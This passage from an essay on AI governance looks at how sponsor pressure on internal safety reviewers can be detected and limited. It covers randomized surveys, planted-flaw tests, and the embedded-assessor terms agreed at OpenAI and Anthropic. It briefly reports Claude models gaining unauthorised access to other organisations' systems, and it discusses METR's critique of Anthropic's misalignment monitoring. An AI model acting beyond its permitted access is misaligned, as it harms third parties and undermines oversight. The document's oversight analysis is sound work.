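| Findings changed after contact with the sponsor | Findings soften and nobody records new evidence | The sponsor corrected a mistake and nobody wrote it down |
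| Time allowed against time asked for | Reviewers ask for four weeks and get one | They have already tested a very similar model |
| Reviewers' later promotions and departures | People who objected do worse than people who didn't | There are few reviewers, and people leave for many reasons |
| Anonymous surveys | Reviewers report pressure | Some of them count hard questions as pressure |
| Later incidents compared with the original verdicts | Incidents follow confident approvals | Nobody could have foreseen them |

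Good results can be misleading too. A low override rate may mean executives respect the reviewers, or that reviewers object only when they are sure to win. Similarly, reviewers who expect a refusal will ask for less time, so before anyone tells them the launch date, they should write down how long they need.

Changed findings are the most direct evidence of pressure. To measure the changes, internal audit needs a dated copy of the findings from before the sponsor saw them. METR (2026) kept a public record of this kind in May, when it published its original and updated reviews of part of an Anthropic risk report, each with an appendix on the differences. The updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. A review body could keep its drafts in the same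 way, but they would not show any objection that a reviewer softened before writing her first draft.

Career outcomes matter a great deal to reviewers, but a small group produces little data about them. Suppose four of a company's eight reviewers have objected to a launch and four haven't. The company later promotes one of the objectors and three of the others. A gap at least that large against the objectors would arise by chance about 24% of the time. Internal audit should therefore read the files behind each promotion decision instead of relying on the totals.

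Surveys have a similar problem, because in a team of eight a manager can often guess who gave which answer. An outside body can run the survey and include the engineers who supply evidence to reviewers. It can also ask each person to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" on heads and tell the truth on tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but the total still gives an estimate of how many people's true answer is "yes". If 139 of 200 people answer "yes", about 100 of those answers come from the coin. The other 39 come from the 100 or so people who told the truth, so the estimate is 39%. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, but with only eight people it would be too wide for the estimate to be of any use.

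The question also needs to be specific. "Has anyone asked you to change a finding without giving you new evidence?" is better than "Do you feel pressure?"

Serious incidents are too rare to be a reliable measure, even though they look like the most objective one. Suppose reviewers approve sixty launches and put the chance of a serious incident at 1% for each. Even if the true chance were 3%, the company would have a 16% chance of getting through all sixty without one. Incidents also can't show whether the reviewers were right to block a project, because a blocked project never launches. Near misses are more useful because they happen more often, if people report them.

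The number of incidents found also depends on how thoroughly the company searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. The search found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. These contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anyone who judged the original reviewers by the July count of three would have been using incomplete evidence.

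### Planting a flawed project

With a real project, nobody knows for certain whether the reviewers ought to have blocked it. Internal audit can get round this by submitting a project with a flaw that it put there itself. Airports do something similar with software that adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. A test of reviewers could work like this:

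1. Two engineers from outside the review body take an old project and spoil its evidence, perhaps by deleting the failed runs from a test. Internal audit keeps a sealed description of the flaw.
2. A coin toss decides whether the project goes in under the name of a senior sponsor, who has agreed to this, or of a middle manager.
3. The reviewers handle it like any other project.
4. As soon as they give their verdict, internal audit tells them about the test and withdraws the project.

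Suppose reviewers catch five of six flaws when there is no senior name and two of six when there is one. Even a gap this large is weak evidence that the name affects reviewers. They caught seven of the twelve flaws altogether. If the name made no difference, there would be 792 equally likely ways for those seven to fall among the twelve projects, and 96 of them would have at least five in the group without a senior name, a chance of about 12% (a one-sided *p*-value of 0.12).

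If a senior sponsor's name cut reviewers' catch rate from 83% to 33%, a test with six projects in each group would find a significant difference at the usual 5% level only about 39% of the time. With twelve projects in each group, if reviewers caught ten without the senior name and four with it, the *p*-value would be about 0.02.

A board shouldn't wait for statistical proof that reviewers defer to senior sponsors before it acts. Demanding that proof would repeat the mistake of demanding proof that a launch is dangerous. A *p*-value of 0.12 is enough to justify a remedy as easy as hiding sponsors' names from reviewers during the first week, but it would be weak grounds for replacing the head of the review body. The board also needs to know that the reviewers missed five of the twelve flaws, whether or not the sponsor's name influenced them.

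The tests take a lot of reviewers' time if they treat them as real projects. In the earlier example of a company with eight reviewers, each first review took six weeks, so twelve planted projects would take 72 weeks, nearly half of the reviewers' spare time in a year. A quicker version would plant a flaw in a single document that takes two days to check. Twelve of those would take about five weeks, but they would test only how carefully reviewers read, not whether reviewers would find a problem in the model itself.

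Using planted projects also means deceiving people, as Hofling deceived the nurses with his telephone calls. When reviewers take the job, they should agree to be tested without being told when. Internal audit should report results only for the whole group, because reviewers rated on their own results would have another reason to fear for their careers. It should plant only flaws that are safe to describe, and never tamper with a system that people are using.

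A reviewer who finds something alarming in a real project may assume it is a test and respond too slowly, so the company has to tell reviewers to treat every flaw as real. The duty officer who handles urgent concerns should know about each test, so he can step in before a false alarm stops real work.

Tests with planted projects should not go as far as having an executive pretend to threaten a reviewer. The reviewer's fear would be real, and the test would teach reviewers that executives make such threats. Planted projects can therefore measure how much reviewers defer to an executive's name on a form, but can't show how they would respond to a phone call from that executive.

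### OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors

Internal auditors also work for the company, even if they report to the board, so there is a good case for letting outsiders check on insiders. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks arise earlier, inside the company, and many depend on its procedures and norms as much as on the model. No test of a finished model would reveal pressure on reviewers, for example.

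OpenAI agreed terms with four outside organisations in November 2026. The company announced that, depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length.

The terms on talking to employees matter most to a reviewer under pressure, and they are restrictive. OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reported. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied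 that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

A reviewer who softened a verdict after a call from a sponsor would be unwise to treat the assessors as a confidential route for reporting it. Unless she is already on the list, the company will know she approached them by the time she has told them much. If the call left no written trace, her story can't appear in public without the company's agreement. OpenAI has a legitimate reason for this rule, since it keeps rumours and trade secrets out of published reports.

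Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms for handling disputes. The pilot covers six weeks from early December. A disagreement over access or redactions goes first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee. OpenAI decides whether to grant extra access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is sensible, and internal reviewers could use the same right to publish, because a public list of refused tests would be embarrassing enough to make some refusals less likely.

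The protocols in OpenAI's announcement also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict moves between an assessor and the company it assesses. Both matter because an assessor who hopes for a job at OpenAI has much the same conflict as a reviewer who hopes to join the sponsor's team. OpenAI can reject particular members of Transluce's staff, on grounds that include conflicts of interest, so it has some say over who examines it. But it didn't choose Transluce's leaders and doesn't pay them, and Transluce accepts only computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI.

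Organisations, like people, can have conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of the four, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. The work may be valuable, but the public should not count it as an independent check.

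OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information and for a delay before publication, but in Apollo's case it can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is standard for security flaws, because publishing one early would help attackers. That would be a poor reason to delay publishing a finding that an executive had overridden a reviewer, since no attacker could use it.

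Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn nothing from this pilot about the decision to let staff use a model, even though the Hugging Face break-in involved an unreleased model. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, so the directors can act on the unpublished results.

### METR's work at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further with METR, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. It says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate, which is stricter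 than anything it has published about its own reviewers. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture on more limited terms.

Five days later, METR published its best-known review of Anthropic, which it had done under the older, weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from acting against people's intentions. They thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than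 the public evidence suggested.

METR, a knowledgeable outsider that had read more than the public, found the conclusion plausible and the evidence thin. It couldn't confirm that the evidence was complete, because it worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. If a sponsor had persuaded somebody to leave out a bad result, METR would have had little chance of noticing. The review also didn't check how Anthropic treats its internal reviewers.

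Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. That is encouraging, but it is one review, and the public might never have heard of a review that Anthropic did veto.

METR has since had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. The agreement allowed METR to disclose these redactions, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

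In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Holden Karnofsky had described this kind of judgment as under pressure. The disagreement shows that an outsider with good access can question such a judgment in public. It isn't evidence that anybody at Anthropic gave in to pressure, because people can honestly read the same ambiguous evidence differently.

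Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a new threshold for automated AI research among the recent changes to the company's policy. The change may have good technical reasons, but a board should still ask who proposed it and how close the latest model was to the old threshold, because moving a threshold can have the same effect as softening a reviewer's verdict.

### The White House deadlines

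On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general). Six companies signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

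The accord had no dates at first, but in early December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company should have formed an internal team to monitor model safety, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The list includes no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

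These commitments may create more jobs for reviewers, but they do little to protect them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could meet the December deadline even if it put its new team under the head of product, let that executive set the team's pay and ignored every objection the team made. It could also choose an auditor known for leniency, as the factories in Gujarat could.

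The standards due in January offer a better opportunity. A company could include rules that require the review body to log every objection and override, and that let the auditor read the log and interview reviewers without a manager in the room. The board committee could ask for the six measures at its first meeting. The company would be unable to supply many of them, but the directors would at least learn what it needs to start recording.

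The published terms at OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar gap. They cover what outsiders can see and publish, and the topics announced for OpenAI's four assessors all concern models, tests and monitoring. Those topics don't include a reviewer's pay, her performance rating or the reasons for her dismissal. Transluce will examine the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, so it might notice that a test was missing. It would then need to ask why, but the person who knows may not be on the approved list.

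### Outsiders who need access

Sponsors can put pressure on outsiders as well. If an assessor publishes a harsh report, the company may not renew the access agreement, leaving the assessor with much less to assess. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and it is too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

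Money is a smaller problem for METR. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free access to models. But having friends at the company or working in its office could still bias METR's staff, much as being assigned a client biased the advisers in the earlier experiments.

Gyges is right that METR can't check Anthropic in the way a regulator checks a bank. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, he cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisors, and METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Still, Gyges goes too far in calling this "not a meaningful check". In October, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence when Anthropic could still have vetoed the review. In November, it disputed Anthropic's judgment on a threshold.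 A captured assessor would probably have done neither. Outsiders can't tell whether METR would be as blunt if its findings were likely to stop a launch worth billions of dollars.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that outsiders can judge them too. Other scientists could then see which evaluators are competent and tough, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. The principle is good, but the redactions at Anthropic show its limits. If the public can't see most of the important evidence, it must largely trust METR's judgment, and somebody else with full access has to check that judgment. A board committee could do this, but a government body that doesn't need the company's permission would be better.

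Drawing on the lessons from Gujarat, companies could also make outside auditors harder to pressure by giving up some control over them. The six signatories could pay into a common fund and let an independent office choose each company's auditor at random from a qualified list. The agreement would last two years, and the company could end it early only for a serious security breach that the office had confirmed. An auditor would then have little to lose by publishing an unwelcome finding. Only a handful of organisations are capable of this work, so the list would be short, and some of them would have to give up other work for the companies they might audit.

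The auditor should also meet every internal reviewer alone for an hour each quarter. Because everyone has a meeting, a sponsor learns nothing from seeing that a particular reviewer had one. The auditor would ask whether anyone had tried to change a finding without new evidence, check the answers against the dated drafts, and report to the board committee without naming the reviewer. For eight reviewers, the meetings would take 32 hours a year.
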